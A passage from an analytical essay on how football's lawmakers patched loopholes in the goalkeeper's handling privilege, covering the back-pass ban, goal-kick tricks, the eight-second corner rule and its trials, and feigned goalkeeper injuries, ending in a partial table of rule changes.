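The next workaround came from a change to a different Law, the one on goal kicks. A team takes a goal kick from its own goal area after an attacker puts the ball over the goal line. Since 1938 the ball had not been in play until it left the penalty area, so a goalkeeper could not exchange passes with a defender beside him. From the 2019–20 season, the ball was in play as soon as the kicker moved it.

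IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2019/20* presentation lists three aims, including increasing playing time, and every change that year had to serve at least one of them. But the new goal kick also allowed a goalkeeper to scoop the ball up to a defender a few yards away, who headed or chested it back into the goalkeeper's hands. The goalkeeper could then carry it forward and throw it or kick it from his hands, instead of kicking it off the ground.

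A defender who headed or chested a goal kick back to his goalkeeper did not break the back-pass ban, which covered only kicked passes. The move was obviously contrived, but the trick clause did not mention goal kicks, and it was unclear which player was the offender. The defender had only headed a ball that came to him. The goalkeeper had started the move, but the clause had always concerned passes to the goalkeeper, not passes by him.

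Tabarelli points out that the trick was old. Before 1938, when the ball also did not have to leave the area at a goal kick, players lobbed it to the goalkeeper, or he lobbed it to them. In 1992 IFAB's Law on free kicks still prohibited a goalkeeper from receiving the ball into his hands from a kick in his own area "in order that he may thereafter kick it into play". A similar sentence about goal kicks would have settled the matter in 2019, when IFAB again allowed the ball to stay in the area. By then the back-pass ban had given goalkeepers a new reason to want the ball headed to them.

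In 2020 IFAB ruled that the goal kick should be retaken, as it had for free kicks in 1997. A retake stopped the goalkeeper from keeping the ball but did not by itself penalize his team. A team protecting a lead would even have benefited from the time it took to set the ball down again.

A year later, at its meeting on 5 March 2021, IFAB chose a stronger remedy. It extended the trick clause to goal kicks and specified that the referee should caution the instigator, according to IFAB's *135th Annual General Meeting of The International Football Association Board* (2021). The clause in IFAB's *Laws of the Game 2021/22* applies to a player who "initiates" a trick for the ball to reach the goalkeeper, where earlier versions said "uses". The offender is therefore the player who starts the trick, so a goalkeeper who scoops the ball up for a defender to head back receives the caution himself. His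 opponents get an indirect free kick whether or not he catches the return.

### The failed clearance

IFAB also loosened the ban in 2019, allowing a goalkeeper to use his hands after he has clearly kicked the ball, or tried to kick it, to put it into play. Suppose a defender passes to his goalkeeper, who miscues a kick upfield so that the ball spins up in front of his own goal with a forward closing in. Under the 1992 wording he could not catch it, because a team-mate had deliberately kicked it to him and nobody else had touched it since.

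A goalkeeper who swings at the ball has shown that he was not planning to pick it up, so punishing him does nothing to prevent time-wasting. But under the 1992 rule it made no difference whether the goalkeeper had used his feet first, whereas the exception requires the referee to decide whether a feeble kick was a real clearance. In theory a goalkeeper could miskick on purpose and then pick the ball up, but he would risk leaving a loose ball in front of an empty goal to gain only a few seconds.

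### What the ban did to play

Italy's goalkeeper, Francesco Antonioli, was the first to be punished under the ban, within an hour of its first official use. He picked up a back-pass in the opening Olympic match, and Joe-Max Moore scored for the United States from the free kick, 15 yards out. The ban also confused spectators. The Square Ball's *Big John, John* (2021) recounts from the television commentary that the crowd at the Makita Tournament roared when Stuttgart's goalkeeper picked up a team-mate's header, because many of them did not know that this was still legal.

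English goalkeepers struggled with the ban for months, and many simply kicked back-passes into the stands. In September 1992 Simon Tracey of Sheffield United tried to dribble past a Tottenham forward and ran the ball out of play. He wrestled with a ball boy for it and brought down an opponent who wanted to take a quick throw-in, and the referee sent him off. The magazine *World Soccer* ran a campaign to save the back-pass. In February 1993 the columnist Jones, in *Football governors who are a law unto themselves*, called the ban "ridiculous" and wrote that it had achieved nothing, unless gross errors improved the spectacle.

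The ban changed how goalkeepers trained. Justin Bryant, an American who kept goal for the small English club Boreham Wood, told 99% Invisible that a goalkeepers' session in the 1980s included no work with the feet. After 1992 his coach added it to every session. Craig Forrest of Ipswich Town said that goalkeepers who were uncomfortable with the ball at their feet were soon out of the game, however good they were at everything else. Hurrey's impression, which is not based on a count, is that the ban made hundreds of players useless.

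Over the following decades, coaches began to treat the goalkeeper as an extra passer. The usual example is Ederson, a Brazilian whom Pep Guardiola used at Manchester City to start attacks with passes of five to fifty yards. FIFA wrote in its 1997 statement that nobody had really foreseen the goalkeeper as "the planner and initiator of attacks", although Roose had described his own game in much the same way before 1912.

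It is less certain that the ban opened up the pitch. Gordon Strachan, the injured captain of Leeds United, thought it had when he commentated on his team's match against Stuttgart in August 1992. He said the Leeds goalkeeper would previously have picked up a back-pass, spent five or six seconds sending his team-mates up to the halfway line, and then kicked the ball to a forward with only twenty or thirty yards to play in. Now he had to kick it at once, while both teams were still spread out.

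Strachan was describing one passage of play in a friendly. Half a season later, Jones complained that teams were still squeezing as many as twenty players into the middle of the pitch. Blatter agreed that midfield was too crowded and wanted to replace throw-ins with kick-ins to create more space. Teams may have found other ways to push up, or the effect may have been too small to notice among the other things that affect how a team plays.

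Hurrey also credits the ban with making players fitter, because they lost the rest they used to get while the goalkeeper held the ball. The explanation is reasonable, but the podcast's only figure is that outfield players now run about seven miles in a match. It gives no comparable figure from before 1992 to show an increase, and changes in training, diet and substitutions since then could also explain one.

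The podcast's narrator goes too far in saying that the ban "completely did away with time-wasting". It stopped defenders from passing the ball back for the goalkeeper to pick up whenever they wanted a pause, but it did nothing to make goalkeepers release the ball sooner after catching a shot or cross. In February 1993, seven months after the ban took effect, IFAB asked referees to enforce the four-step limit more strictly. Blatter remarked that the limit had in practice become "a 16-step rule".

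## How long the goalkeeper may hold the ball, 1997 to 2026

Before 2000 the Laws set no limit in seconds on how long a goalkeeper could hold the ball. IFAB's *Laws of the Game 1997 1998* (1997) included the four-step limit and, separately, "wastes time" in its list of goalkeeping offences, leaving the referee to decide how much delay was too much. Under an instruction issued that summer, which The Independent reported was mandatory, referees had to treat anything longer than five to six seconds as time-wasting and award an indirect free kick.

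The instruction replaced the referee's judgement about time-wasting with something close to a fixed time limit, without changing the Law. Holding the ball for seven seconds counted as time-wasting whatever the reason, so the referee no longer had to decide whether the goalkeeper meant to waste time.

IFAB dropped the step count in 2000 and wrote the time limit into Law 12, settling on six seconds. FIFA's *Amendments to the 2000 Laws of the Game* (2000), a circular to national associations, gave the official reason that time-wasting by a goalkeeper with the ball in his hands "is now measured in time rather than distance". The circular still counted five goalkeeping offences, but FIFA's *Laws of the Game 2001* (2001) had only four, without the general offence "wastes time". IFAB may have thought that the six-second limit made it unnecessary.

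### Why referees stopped counting

Referees hardly ever applied the six-second Law. The best-known exception came in the 2012 Olympic women's semi-final between Canada and the United States. The referee, Christina Pedersen, penalised Canada's goalkeeper, Erin McLeod, for holding the ball for 12 seconds. According to *Football's Unenforced Laws*, an article on a goalkeeping website, the officials had already warned McLeod about slowing down play. Critics still considered the decision draconian.

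IFAB's *Goalkeepers controlling the ball with their hand(s)/arm(s)* (2025), a set of questions and answers about the new Law, gives two reasons why the old one was not enforced. The first is that IFAB thought positioning the defenders for an indirect free kick near the goal usually disrupted the game more than the goalkeeper had. Defenders normally have to stand at least ten yards from the ball at a free kick. When an indirect free kick is closer to the goal than that, they have to line up on the goal line between the posts, and the referee has to get them there and keep them there until the kick.

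The other reason was that the punishment was too severe for the offence. An indirect free kick inside the penalty area gives the attacking team a very good chance to score, but a goalkeeper who held the ball for seven seconds had taken very little away from them. Opponents don't have possession while the goalkeeper is holding the ball, and they can't win it because the Laws forbid them to challenge him.

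*Goalkeeper holding the ball for too long* (2024), IFAB's protocol for the later trials, suggests a third reason. It divides goalkeepers into three groups. Those who want to start a quick attack release the ball well within six seconds. Others want to release it but can't find a team-mate, or have players in their way after a corner, and usually need six to eight seconds. Time-wasters take considerably longer, sometimes 20 seconds or more. Enforcing the six-second limit exactly would therefore have punished many goalkeepers who were not wasting time. IFAB used this finding to justify a longer limit and did not list it among the reasons for non-enforcement, but the prospect of punishing these goalkeepers must have made referees more reluctant to enforce the limit.

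Referees had in effect replaced the fixed time limit with their own standard, and intervened only when a delay became outrageous. If they also gave a warning first, as they did with McLeod, a goalkeeper could waste time without being penalised until the warning, and then stop.

### What IFAB changed in 2025

At its meeting in Belfast on 1 March 2025, IFAB voted unanimously to change the rule, according to FIFA's *The IFAB tackles goalkeeper time wasting* (2025). The new version raised the limit to eight seconds, required referees to count down the last five visibly, and replaced the free kick with a corner kick.

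The two extra seconds were for goalkeepers who needed six to eight seconds to release the ball. They also let time-wasters legally hold the ball for two seconds longer than before, though in practice time-wasters had been taking far more than two extra seconds. IFAB accepted a slightly more lenient limit so that referees could apply it without punishing honest goalkeepers.

For the countdown, the referee raises a hand and shows the seconds on his fingers, as referees in futsal and beach soccer already do with a four-second limit. IFAB wanted to help goalkeepers avoid being penalised and to let their team-mates know when to make themselves available. The countdown probably also puts pressure on the referee to enforce the limit, because both teams and the crowd can see when it reaches zero. Under the old Law he counted in his head, and nobody else could tell whether he had reached six seconds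 or twelve.

IFAB chose a corner because referees can set one up much faster than a free kick in the penalty area, and because goalkeepers don't want to concede one. The attacking team takes it from the side nearer to where the goalkeeper was standing. During the trials, competitions could choose a throw-in level with the penalty mark instead, but participants thought a corner was the stronger deterrent.

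The referee still has to judge when the goalkeeper has clear control of the ball, which is when the count begins, even if the goalkeeper is on the ground. IFAB emphasised this because time-wasters often catch the ball, fall over unnecessarily and stay down with nobody near them, which would delay the count if it began only when they stood up.

English referees have more leeway. The Premier League (2025) asked them for "sensible application" in the handbook it publishes with the referees' organisation, PGMO. They should start counting only when the goalkeeper has full control and no opponent is obstructing him, and should not penalise him if he is starting to release the ball as the countdown ends. Both allowances are fair to goalkeepers, but they let a goalkeeper legally hold the ball for noticeably longer than eight seconds. A catch in a crowd might add two seconds at the start, and a slow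 throwing action one more at the end.

A limit in seconds, like a limit in steps, gives forwards a reason to get in the goalkeeper's way. In the 1960s IFAB took about two years to respond to forwards who might force a goalkeeper into a fifth step. This time it dealt with the problem from the start. If an opponent prevents the goalkeeper from releasing the ball in time, the goalkeeper's team gets a free kick, unless the referee plays advantage.

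The penalties for repeat offenders are mild. Under the trial protocol, a goalkeeper received a warning for his first offence and a yellow card for any later one. In England, he concedes only a corner for his first offence, also gets a warning for his second, and gets a yellow card for his third, according to the Premier League's *What's new in 2025/26* (2025).

### The trials in Malta, England and Italy

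IFAB based the change on trials in more than 400 competitive matches. Independent observers, who were also referees, timed how long the goalkeepers held the ball. In 179 matches in Malta, no goalkeeper held it for more than eight seconds. In 160 matches in England and 80 in Italy, goalkeepers exceeded the limit five times, an average of once every 48 matches. These offences occurred in four matches, always towards the end of the match.

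Bolavip (2025), citing ESPN, reported a different number, with only three corners in the trials, all in England. Both figures could be right, because Bolavip was counting corners and some of the trial competitions used throw-ins. Bolavip also gave no separate figure for Italy. Three corners in England and two throw-ins in Italy would make five offences, but IFAB has not published a breakdown that would confirm this.

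Malta's perfect record is slightly surprising. If Maltese goalkeepers had been as likely to offend as those in England and Italy, where there was an offence in one match out of 60, the chance of no offences in 179 matches would have been about 5%. It may have been luck, or Maltese goalkeepers may have been more careful, or the observers there may have started their watches later.

In surveys of participating coaches, goalkeepers and referees, 63.7% thought the change had a positive impact on the game, 72.5% thought it made the game faster, and 87.6% found the countdown helpful. IFAB admitted that some goalkeepers were less enthusiastic, but it did not publish separate results for each group or say how many people replied. Trials usually last two years, but IFAB cut this one short because there had been so few offences and the feedback was good.

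Hardly any goalkeeper exceeded eight seconds, so the trials showed that goalkeepers could comply with the rule. They are much weaker evidence of how much the rule changed behaviour, because IFAB published no holding times from the same competitions before the trials or from similar matches under the old Law. In Italy, for example, goalkeepers released the ball within four seconds 61% of the time, but they may have done so just as often before the trial.

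The matches also differed from those in which time-wasting matters most. IFAB excluded the top two divisions of every country and senior international teams. The English matches were in Premier League 2, an under-21 competition. Howard Webb, the head of English professional refereeing, was overseeing the experiment there (FourFourTwo's *Premier League trialing major rule change* reported his account). A young goalkeeper trying to impress his coaches has less to gain from wasting time to protect a 1–0 lead than a senior professional fighting relegation. Everyone also knew it was a trial, which may have made the goalkeepers more careful and the referees stricter than they would be later.

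IFAB changed the time limit and the punishment and added a countdown at the same time, so the trials can't show which change had the most effect. Some competitions used corners and others throw-ins, so IFAB could have compared the two, but it reported only which one participants thought would deter goalkeepers more. A countdown with the old free kick might also have worked, if referees had been willing to award the kick.

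### Why a lighter penalty can deter more

In the 2024 protocol, IFAB argued that goalkeepers hold on to the ball partly to avoid losing possession, so losing it would deter them. A restart that cost them possession without giving the opponents too much could be effective if referees enforced it systematically. A simple condition makes the argument more precise. A goalkeeper who cares only about the result should release the ball in time if

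chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the delay.

All three can be expressed in goals. Suppose a goalkeeper whose team is winning holds the ball for ten seconds too long, and his opponents score at a rate of 1.5 goals per 90 minutes. Ten seconds is 1/540 of 90 minutes, so they lose about 0.0028 goals on average, which is the goalkeeper's gain if the referee does not add the time back at the end.

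The harm from conceding a corner depends on how often teams score from corners. TNT Sports (2025), using data from the statistics company Opta, challenged Premier League teams to score from more than 6.4% of their corners in 2025–26, which implies that no team had beaten that rate the season before. A typical team must have scored less often, so half that rate, 3.2%, is a cautious guess. IFAB considers the chance of a goal from an indirect free kick in the penalty area high but gives no scoring rate, so the table assumes 25%. The table also assumes that referees punished 1% of offences under the old Law and punish 90% under the new one.

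| Punishment | Chance of punishment | Chance of a goal | Expected cost in goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect free kick | 1% | 25% | 0.0025 |
| Corner, at half the best team's rate | 90% | 3.2% | 0.029 |
| Corner, at the best team's rate | 90% | 6.4% | 0.058 |

With these numbers, the goalkeeper gains 0.0028 goals by delaying and loses slightly less than that, on average, under the free-kick rule, so he should keep wasting time. Under the corner rule, he loses at least ten times as much as he gains, even though each corner is far less dangerous than a free kick.

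The 25% is a guess, but the result does not depend on it much. Even if every indirect free kick in the penalty area led to a goal, the corner would still be the stronger deterrent on the cautious estimate for corners, provided that referees had been punishing fewer than about 3% of offences under the old Law. IFAB describes enforcement as rare but has never published a rate, so this condition can't be checked exactly.

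The calculation leaves out some of what a goalkeeper gains from holding the ball. His team-mates can rest and organise, and a team under pressure can break its opponents' rhythm. If these benefits were worth ten times as much as the seconds themselves, they would roughly cancel out the cautious estimate of the harm from conceding a corner. On the other hand, the table also leaves out the loss of possession that comes with conceding a corner.

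The two factors on the left of the condition are also not independent. Referees were reluctant to award the free kick because it was so severe, so a harsher penalty would probably have made punishment even rarer. By switching to a corner, IFAB gave up most of the severity in the hope that referees would punish the offence much more often. But on the same assumptions, a free kick deters the goalkeeper if referees punish just over 1% of offences, while a corner does so only if they punish nearly 9%. If referees went back to enforcing the rule as rarely as before, the 2025 version would be a weaker deterrent than the one it replaced.

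Corners became more dangerous soon after IFAB chose them as the punishment for holding the ball too long. In 2025–26 Arsenal scored 19 goals from corners, a Premier League record, according to Sky Sports' *Set piece again, ole ole!*. In *The corner kick in 2026*, the football analyst Michael Caley (2026) attributes part of a large rise in set-piece goals to a new tactic in which attackers crowd around the goalkeeper to stop him reaching the ball. The punishment therefore became more severe without any change to the goalkeeper's Law. It may become less severe again, because referees have become stricter about how teams attack corners in 2026–27 and the tactic seems to be in decline.

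### The first season and after

The Club World Cup in June and July 2025 was the first major tournament played under the new rule. Bolavip counted two corners in 62 matches for holding the ball too long, or one every 31 matches. This rate is somewhat higher than in the English and Italian trials, but two cases are too few for the difference to mean much.

The Premier League had its first case on 16 August 2025, the second day of its season. The referee, Michael Oliver, penalised Burnley's goalkeeper, Martin Dubravka, at Tottenham (MyKhel's *What is the 8-second Corner Rule* (2025)). Dubravka had collected a cross about three minutes into the match and held the ball for 14 seconds, according to Pulse Sports' *Premier League enforces new ‘eight-second rule’ for goalkeepers* (2025).

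IFAB had a different kind of offence in mind. All five offences in the trials came late in the match, when a team may have a result to protect, but Burnley never led in their 3–0 defeat. Dubravka may just have lost track of the new limit. If the 14-second figure is right and runs from the moment he caught the ball, Oliver either began his count several seconds after the catch or was slow to blow the whistle. A goalkeeper who watches the referee's hand instead of a clock may therefore have more than eight seconds.

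The holding times of Manchester United's Senne Lammens suggest the same thing. He held the ball for an average of 7.68 seconds, the longest in the league, according to Particle News' *Senne Lammens pushes 8 second goalkeeper rule to the limit*, which summarises figures from The Athletic. A goalkeeper could hardly average 7.68 seconds without sometimes going over eight. If Lammens released the ball after four seconds one time in ten, to start a quick attack, the rest of his holds would have to average about 8.1 seconds.

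So Lammens was probably over the limit fairly often by the stopwatch, but not by the referee's count. IFAB intended some of this, since the count does not start until the goalkeeper has clear control. But it also means that a goalkeeper can use nearly all of the allowed time on every hold. Even Lammens, who had the highest average in the comparison, was well short of the 20-second holds that IFAB had complained about.

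Neither the Premier League nor IFAB seems to have published how many corners referees awarded in 2025–26 for goalkeepers holding the ball too long. The total would be hard to interpret by itself, because a low number could mean that goalkeepers obeyed the rule or that referees started the count late. Observers in the trials could distinguish the two because they timed every hold. Doing the same for a whole season would require published stopwatch times for every goalkeeper, ideally with times from 2024–25 for comparison.

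The authorities consider the rule a success. FIFA's *IFAB Annual Business Meeting supports further measures to improve match flow* (2026) reports that IFAB cited positive feedback from around the world in January 2026, when it agreed to use countdowns at throw-ins and goal kicks too. The Irish Examiner's *Law changes for the new Premier League season* (2026) also described the rule as "well received" in its first season. Neither source gives figures, and IFAB was judging its own rule.

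Referees had been awarding corners for holding the ball for a year when a goalkeeper's delay led to one in the World Cup match between Portugal and DR Congo in June 2026. *Μουντιάλ 2026* (2026), a report on the Greek news site iefimerida, called it the first corner in history awarded because of a goalkeeper. The claim makes more sense if it refers to the first such corner at a World Cup, or to the new countdown at goal kicks.

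In the Premier League the ball was in play for only 55% of the time in 2025–26, the lowest share in years, as Caley (2026) reported that October in *New rule changes in soccer are speeding up play*. This share is a poor test of the new rule, because under the Laws the ball is in play while the goalkeeper is holding it. If he releases it after seven seconds instead of fifteen, the game speeds up but the share stays the same. If he holds it too long and concedes a corner, the share falls a little, because play stops until the attackers take the kick.

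The total also varies for other reasons. According to the Premier League, the average time with the ball in play rose from 54 minutes 57 seconds in 2022–23 to 58 minutes 10 seconds a year later, and then fell to 56 minutes 58 seconds, all under the old six-second Law. Caley attributes the drop in 2025–26 to slower throw-ins, free kicks, goal kicks and corners. He found that the ball was in play more again in autumn 2026, after countdowns were introduced at throw-ins and goal kicks. Those countdowns may explain the increase, so it can't show whether referees were still enforcing the eight-second limit.

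No published figures from autumn 2026 show that enforcement is fading, but there is a precedent. In 1993 IFAB told referees to apply the four-step limit strictly, and four years later it had to issue another mandatory instruction to the same effect. The visible countdown should make it harder for referees to stop enforcing the current limit altogether, but they could still relax it without anyone noticing by waiting a little longer before they raise their hands.

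## Feigned injuries and delay at other restarts, 2025 to 2026

A goalkeeper who wants to slow a match down can sit on the grass and signal for the physio instead of holding the ball. His team-mates go to the touchline for instructions from their coach, and then the goalkeeper gets up and plays on. Football has no official timeouts, so people call this a "tactical timeout".

In Liverpool FC's *Premier League to adopt 'goalkeeper tactical timeout' rule in 2026-27*, the Premier League gives three possible aims for a tactical timeout: to waste time, to slow the opponents' momentum, and to let the outfield players talk to their coach. A goalkeeper can also achieve the first two by holding the ball, but his team-mates can't go off for a team talk while the ball is in play.

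In November 2025 the Leeds United manager, Daniel Farke, accused Manchester City's Gianluigi Donnarumma of feigning an injury to "bend the rules", according to the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Such accusations are hard to prove, because a goalkeeper with a sore hip looks much like an uninjured one from the stands.

### Why goalkeepers could stay on

An outfield player who is treated on the pitch normally has to leave it, and his team plays with ten until he returns. A goalkeeper may stay on, so his team loses nothing if he fakes an injury, even when the referee suspects it. IFAB's *Goalkeeper injury*, the protocol for the trials that began in 2026, attributes the tactic to this exemption, which left "no deterrent" to asking for treatment.

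The exemption was already in the guidelines for referees by 2010, when IFAB's *Minutes of the 124th Annual General Meeting* quoted it along with exceptions for severe injuries and for collisions between a goalkeeper and an outfield player. The minutes don't explain it, but the likely reason is that every team must have a goalkeeper, so if he had to go off for treatment, an outfield player would have to take his place in goal.

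At that meeting the Scottish FA complained that the rule for outfield players wasn't working either. It was meant to discourage time-wasting and unnecessary breaks in play, but the Scots said that "in general terms, this has not been successful". They also thought it unfair that a team lost a player because an opponent had fouled him, so they proposed letting fouled players have treatment on the pitch. IFAB turned this down but asked a sub-committee to look at it again. IFAB accepted a second Scottish proposal, which added an exception to the rule for team-mates who had collided with each other.

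The deterrent was weak, probably because the 2010 text let a treated player come back once the match had restarted and the referee waved him on, so his team might be a man short for only a few seconds. The Premier League later made treated players wait 30 seconds, according to Liverpool FC's *Premier League confirms rule changes for 2026-27*. In February 2026 IFAB (2026) set the wait at one minute after the restart. This made the goalkeeper's exemption more valuable, since he was now the only player who could routinely stop the game without leaving his team with ten men for a minute. IFAB agreed at the same meeting to hold trials on goalkeepers' injuries.

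### The World Cup ban and the English trial

FIFA wanted a measure in place for the World Cup that June, so Pierluigi Collina, its head of refereeing, told the coaches of all 48 teams that referees would not let players go to the benches while a goalkeeper was down. "The goalkeeper has the right to be injured," he said, but the other players had no right to a timeout. The National Women's Soccer League in the United States had introduced a similar measure earlier that year, requiring players to stay where they were or gather in the centre circle.

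The ban stopped the team talk, but as MyJoyOnline pointed out, a goalkeeper could still sit down to break up the other team's momentum. Collina said that referees would not card players who tried to reach their coach. The tournament was a poor test of the ban because each half had a three-minute hydration break in which coaches could talk to the whole team.

The English trial penalises the stoppage itself by making an outfield player go off when the team's goalkeeper has treatment on the pitch. The player stays off until a minute after the restart, so the team keeps its goalkeeper but plays with ten, as it would if an outfield player had been treated. IFAB approved the protocol in April 2026, and the English authorities adopted it for the whole men's and women's professional game in 2026–27. The first match under the trial was a League Cup tie between Tranmere and Rochdale, according to Associated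 Press' *EPL to crack down on goalkeepers feigning injury with new trial rule*.

A team-mate also has to leave the pitch if the referee stops play because the goalkeeper seems to be injured, even if the goalkeeper then says he is fine. Otherwise the goalkeeper could go down, wait for the whistle and then refuse treatment. If he needs treatment again before the minute is up, the minute starts again at the next restart.

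IFAB is testing two ways of choosing who leaves the pitch. In the first, the captain leaves, or a player named before kick-off if the goalkeeper is the captain. Australia's A-League is using this version, according to Anfield Index. In the second, which England chose, the coach has ten seconds to nominate a player, or the captain leaves. Under both versions, a player who is about to take a penalty cannot be made to leave.

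The English version is milder, because a coach protecting a lead can choose a tired forward to leave the pitch for a minute and will hardly miss him. The Australian version doesn't give the coach that choice during the match, but he could regain some control by making a less important player captain.

### Ways around the trial

Nobody has to leave if the goalkeeper is bleeding or has a severe injury, especially to the head. The same applies if he and an outfield player have collided and need attention, or if he needs immediate treatment after a physical foul and the referee has given a free kick for it.

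The exception for head injuries is probably the easiest to abuse. A referee can't rule out concussion by looking at a goalkeeper who goes down holding his head, whereas bleeding is much harder to fake. Missing a concussion would also do far more harm than a minute's delay. The goalkeeper does take some risk, since a doctor who believes him may want to take him off.

The collision exception applies only when a second player is involved, but the protocol does not require that player to be an opponent. A defender could bump into his own goalkeeper and go down beside him, and both could receive treatment without their team losing a player.

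The exception for fouls is looser for goalkeepers than for outfield players. A fouled outfield player avoids the minute off only if the referee books or sends off the opponent, but the exception covers a goalkeeper whenever the referee gives a free kick for the foul. He could therefore sit down after a light push at a corner and still be covered, as long as the referee had penalised the push and believed he needed treatment.

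Other openings lie outside the list of exceptions:

- If the ball is already out of play, a goalkeeper can sit down, let the referee come over and then decline treatment. Nobody has to leave, because the referee did not stop play for the injury.
- The minute runs on a continuous clock, so a team with ten players can use some of it up by kicking the ball out and waiting for the next restart.
- The player can return at the start of the next half even if his minute is not up. A stoppage just before half-time therefore costs less than a full minute with ten men, and one just before the final whistle costs almost nothing.

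The trial could also hurt honest goalkeepers. One who has twisted his knee now has a reason to play on, because asking for the physio would leave his team a player short. Forwards have a reason to bump into him in ways the referee might miss, since an unpunished knock that needs treatment gives them a minute against ten men. New Zealand's *Press* made a similar prediction in 1967, that forwards would crowd goalkeepers into taking a fifth step.

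### What a minute with ten players costs

Caley found that teams waiting for a treated player to return concede chances at a rate that would lose them a full match by two goals, or about 0.022 goals per minute. If the opponents normally score 1.5 goals per 90 minutes, taking a minute of play away from them saves about 0.017 goals. A goalkeeper would therefore have to use up about 80 seconds, with the referee adding none of it back, before the delay alone made up for losing a team-mate for a minute.

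The real loss may be smaller. Players often go down when their team is already under pressure, so some of those chances would have come anyway, and an English coach can choose the player he will miss least. Nobody seems to have measured how much a team gains from the coach's instructions or from interrupting its opponents' good spell. A coach who thought his defence was about to collapse might accept a loss of 0.022 goals to reorganise it.

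The penalty seems to have changed how outfield players behave. By 21 October 2026, injury stoppages in Europe's five biggest leagues had fallen to 1.3 a match, from 2.6 the season before, and the time lost to them had fallen by nearly two minutes a match. The remaining stoppages were somewhat longer on average, as one would expect if players had mostly given up the short, unnecessary ones. Some players with real but minor injuries may also have stopped asking for help.

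Caley gives no separate figures for goalkeepers, and neither IFAB nor the English authorities appear to have published results from the trial. It is too early to say whether goalkeepers are sitting down less often, or if more of them are holding their heads when they do.

### Countdowns at throw-ins and goal kicks

IFAB also extended the visible countdown to other restarts in 2026. If the referee thinks a team is taking too long over a throw-in or goal kick, he counts down five seconds. If the ball is still not in play, the other team gets the throw-in, or a corner if it was a goal kick. A player being substituted has ten seconds to leave the pitch. If he takes longer, his replacement has to wait until the first stoppage after a minute of play.

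The five-second limit is fixed, but the referee decides when the count begins. Under the eight-second rule, the count starts once the goalkeeper has control of the ball, but at a goal kick he can take as long as the referee finds reasonable and still have five seconds left. The Premier League reserves the countdown for teams that are "clearly delaying".

It seems to have worked anyway. In Caley's figures for autumn 2026, teams took about two seconds less over each throw-in and about three seconds less over each goal kick. Total delay fell by nearly five minutes a match. Injuries accounted for almost two minutes of the drop, throw-ins for a little over one, and goal kicks and substitutions for about one combined.

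IFAB introduced no countdown for corners, and teams took as long over them as they had the season before. If players had become quicker for some reason other than the countdown, corners should have sped up too. Corners didn't slow down either, so teams had not shifted their time-wasting there from throw-ins.

### Did the eight-second rule move time-wasting elsewhere?

Farke made his complaint about three months after the Premier League began using the eight-second rule. Goalkeepers who could no longer hold on to the ball may have started sitting down instead, which would be a clear case of displacement. Delays reportedly rose from 42 minutes 45 seconds a match in 2024–25 to 45 minutes 35 seconds early in 2025–26, which seems to support this explanation.

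Those figures come from The Guardian's *Long games, less action*, which used data from Opta's parent company, Stats Perform. 24live's *Ball in Play* repeats them in more detail. A delay is the time between the ball going out of play and the restart, which can be a corner, free kick, throw-in, goal kick, kick-off, penalty or dropped ball. It excludes time when the goalkeeper is holding the ball. The total therefore covers the restarts to which delay might have moved, and it rose.

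But it covered only 70 matches, including an extraordinary one between Newcastle and Liverpool in which the ball was out of play for over 63 minutes, 27 of them spent on free kicks. That match alone accounted for about 15 of the 170 extra seconds in the average. The pace of play also recovered, and by March 2026 the ball had been in play for an average of 55 minutes 31 seconds, according to Jones and Adams's *Is time-wasting in the Premier League getting worse?* for BBC Sport. Sky Sports put this at 55.3% of the match, which implies delays of just under 45 minutes. Over most of the season, then, the increase was closer to two minutes than three.

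Much of the early increase came at restarts where teams were trying to score. Throw-ins took 2.1 seconds longer than the year before, and corners took 3.3 seconds longer. Matches in 2024–25 had about ten corners each, and Caley's figures imply 30 to 40 throw-ins, so together they would have added roughly 100 of the 170 seconds.

Teams had a good reason, unrelated to goalkeepers, to take longer over throw-ins. Adrian Clarke, writing for the Premier League, counted 3.99 long throws into the penalty area per match in the first nine rounds, up from 1.52 the season before. A long throw takes time to set up because tall defenders have to walk forward from the other end of the pitch. Brentford took the most long throws and were the slowest team at throw-ins, by almost four seconds.

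Long throws probably don't explain the whole slowdown at throw-ins. There were only two or three more of them per match, so to account for all of it, each would have had to take about half a minute longer than an ordinary throw. Some may have taken that much longer, but it seems too much for an average.

Goal kicks are a better place to look for displacement, because a goalkeeper who can no longer waste time with the ball in his hands can waste it there instead. They took 30.3 seconds in early 2025–26, up from 28.3. The increase could reflect displacement or a longer trend. Jones and Adams report that the average delay at restarts had grown in all but two seasons since Opta began recording it in 2017–18, long before the eight-second rule.

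None of these figures shows whether goalkeepers feigned more injuries. Opta's categories of delay don't include them, and Jones and Adams warn that the data can't distinguish alleged faking from a pause for a video assistant referee check. MyJoyOnline described the tactical timeout as a hot topic "in recent years", which suggests that it was familiar before 2025. IFAB's protocol does not mention the eight-second rule as a cause. The evidence shows only that the rule and the loudest complaints came close together.

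Settling the question would require counting how often goalkeepers received treatment in each season before and after the change, and how often they got up unharmed once the coach had finished talking. Displacement could also be studied under the one-minute rule for treated players. Goalkeepers outside the trials are still exempt from that rule, so teams there could ask the goalkeeper to go down in place of an outfield player. If Caley's count includes goalkeepers, this can't have happened on a large scale, since there were only 1.3 injury stoppages of any kind per match.

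## Whether the football record converges or ratchets

The rules are converging on what the lawmakers want if each patch leaves less harmful exploitation and new patches become rarer. They are ratcheting if lawmakers keep adding clauses and seldom remove any. The table lists seventeen patches to the goalkeeper's handling privilege since IFAB began writing the Laws. It leaves out changes that loosened a rule, such as the 2019 exception for failed clearances. "Detection" means how referees spot or time an offence. The last column gives the number of years until IFAB patched the same loophole or a close variant again. Identifying these repeats is partly a matter of judgement.

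| Year | Loophole | Part changed | Text | Years to next patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1887 | Handling anywhere on the pitch | Wording | Added | 25 |
| 1912 | Bouncing the ball to halfway | Wording | Replaced | None by 2026 |
| 1967 | Restarting the step count with a bounce or toss | Wording | Added | 15 |
| 1982 | Putting the ball down and picking it up again | Wording | Added | 1 |
| 1983 | The same, through flaws in the 1982 text | Wording | Added | 2 |
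| 1985 | Short exchanges with a defender | Wording | Added | 7 |
| 1991 | Parrying the ball to avoid controlling it | Wording | Added, later removed | None by 2026 |
| 1992 | Kicked back-passes | Wording | Added | 1 |
| 1993 | Kneeling or flicking the ball up | Wording, sanction | Added | 4 |
| 1997 | Tricks at free kicks | Wording, sanction | Added | 23 |
| 1997 | Throw-ins to the goalkeeper | Wording | Added | None by 2026 |
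| 1997 | Holding the ball while taking few steps | Detection | Added | 3 |
| 2000 | Holding the ball too long | Wording | Removed | 25 |
| 2020 | Goal kicks headed back to the goalkeeper | Sanction | Ruling only | 1 |
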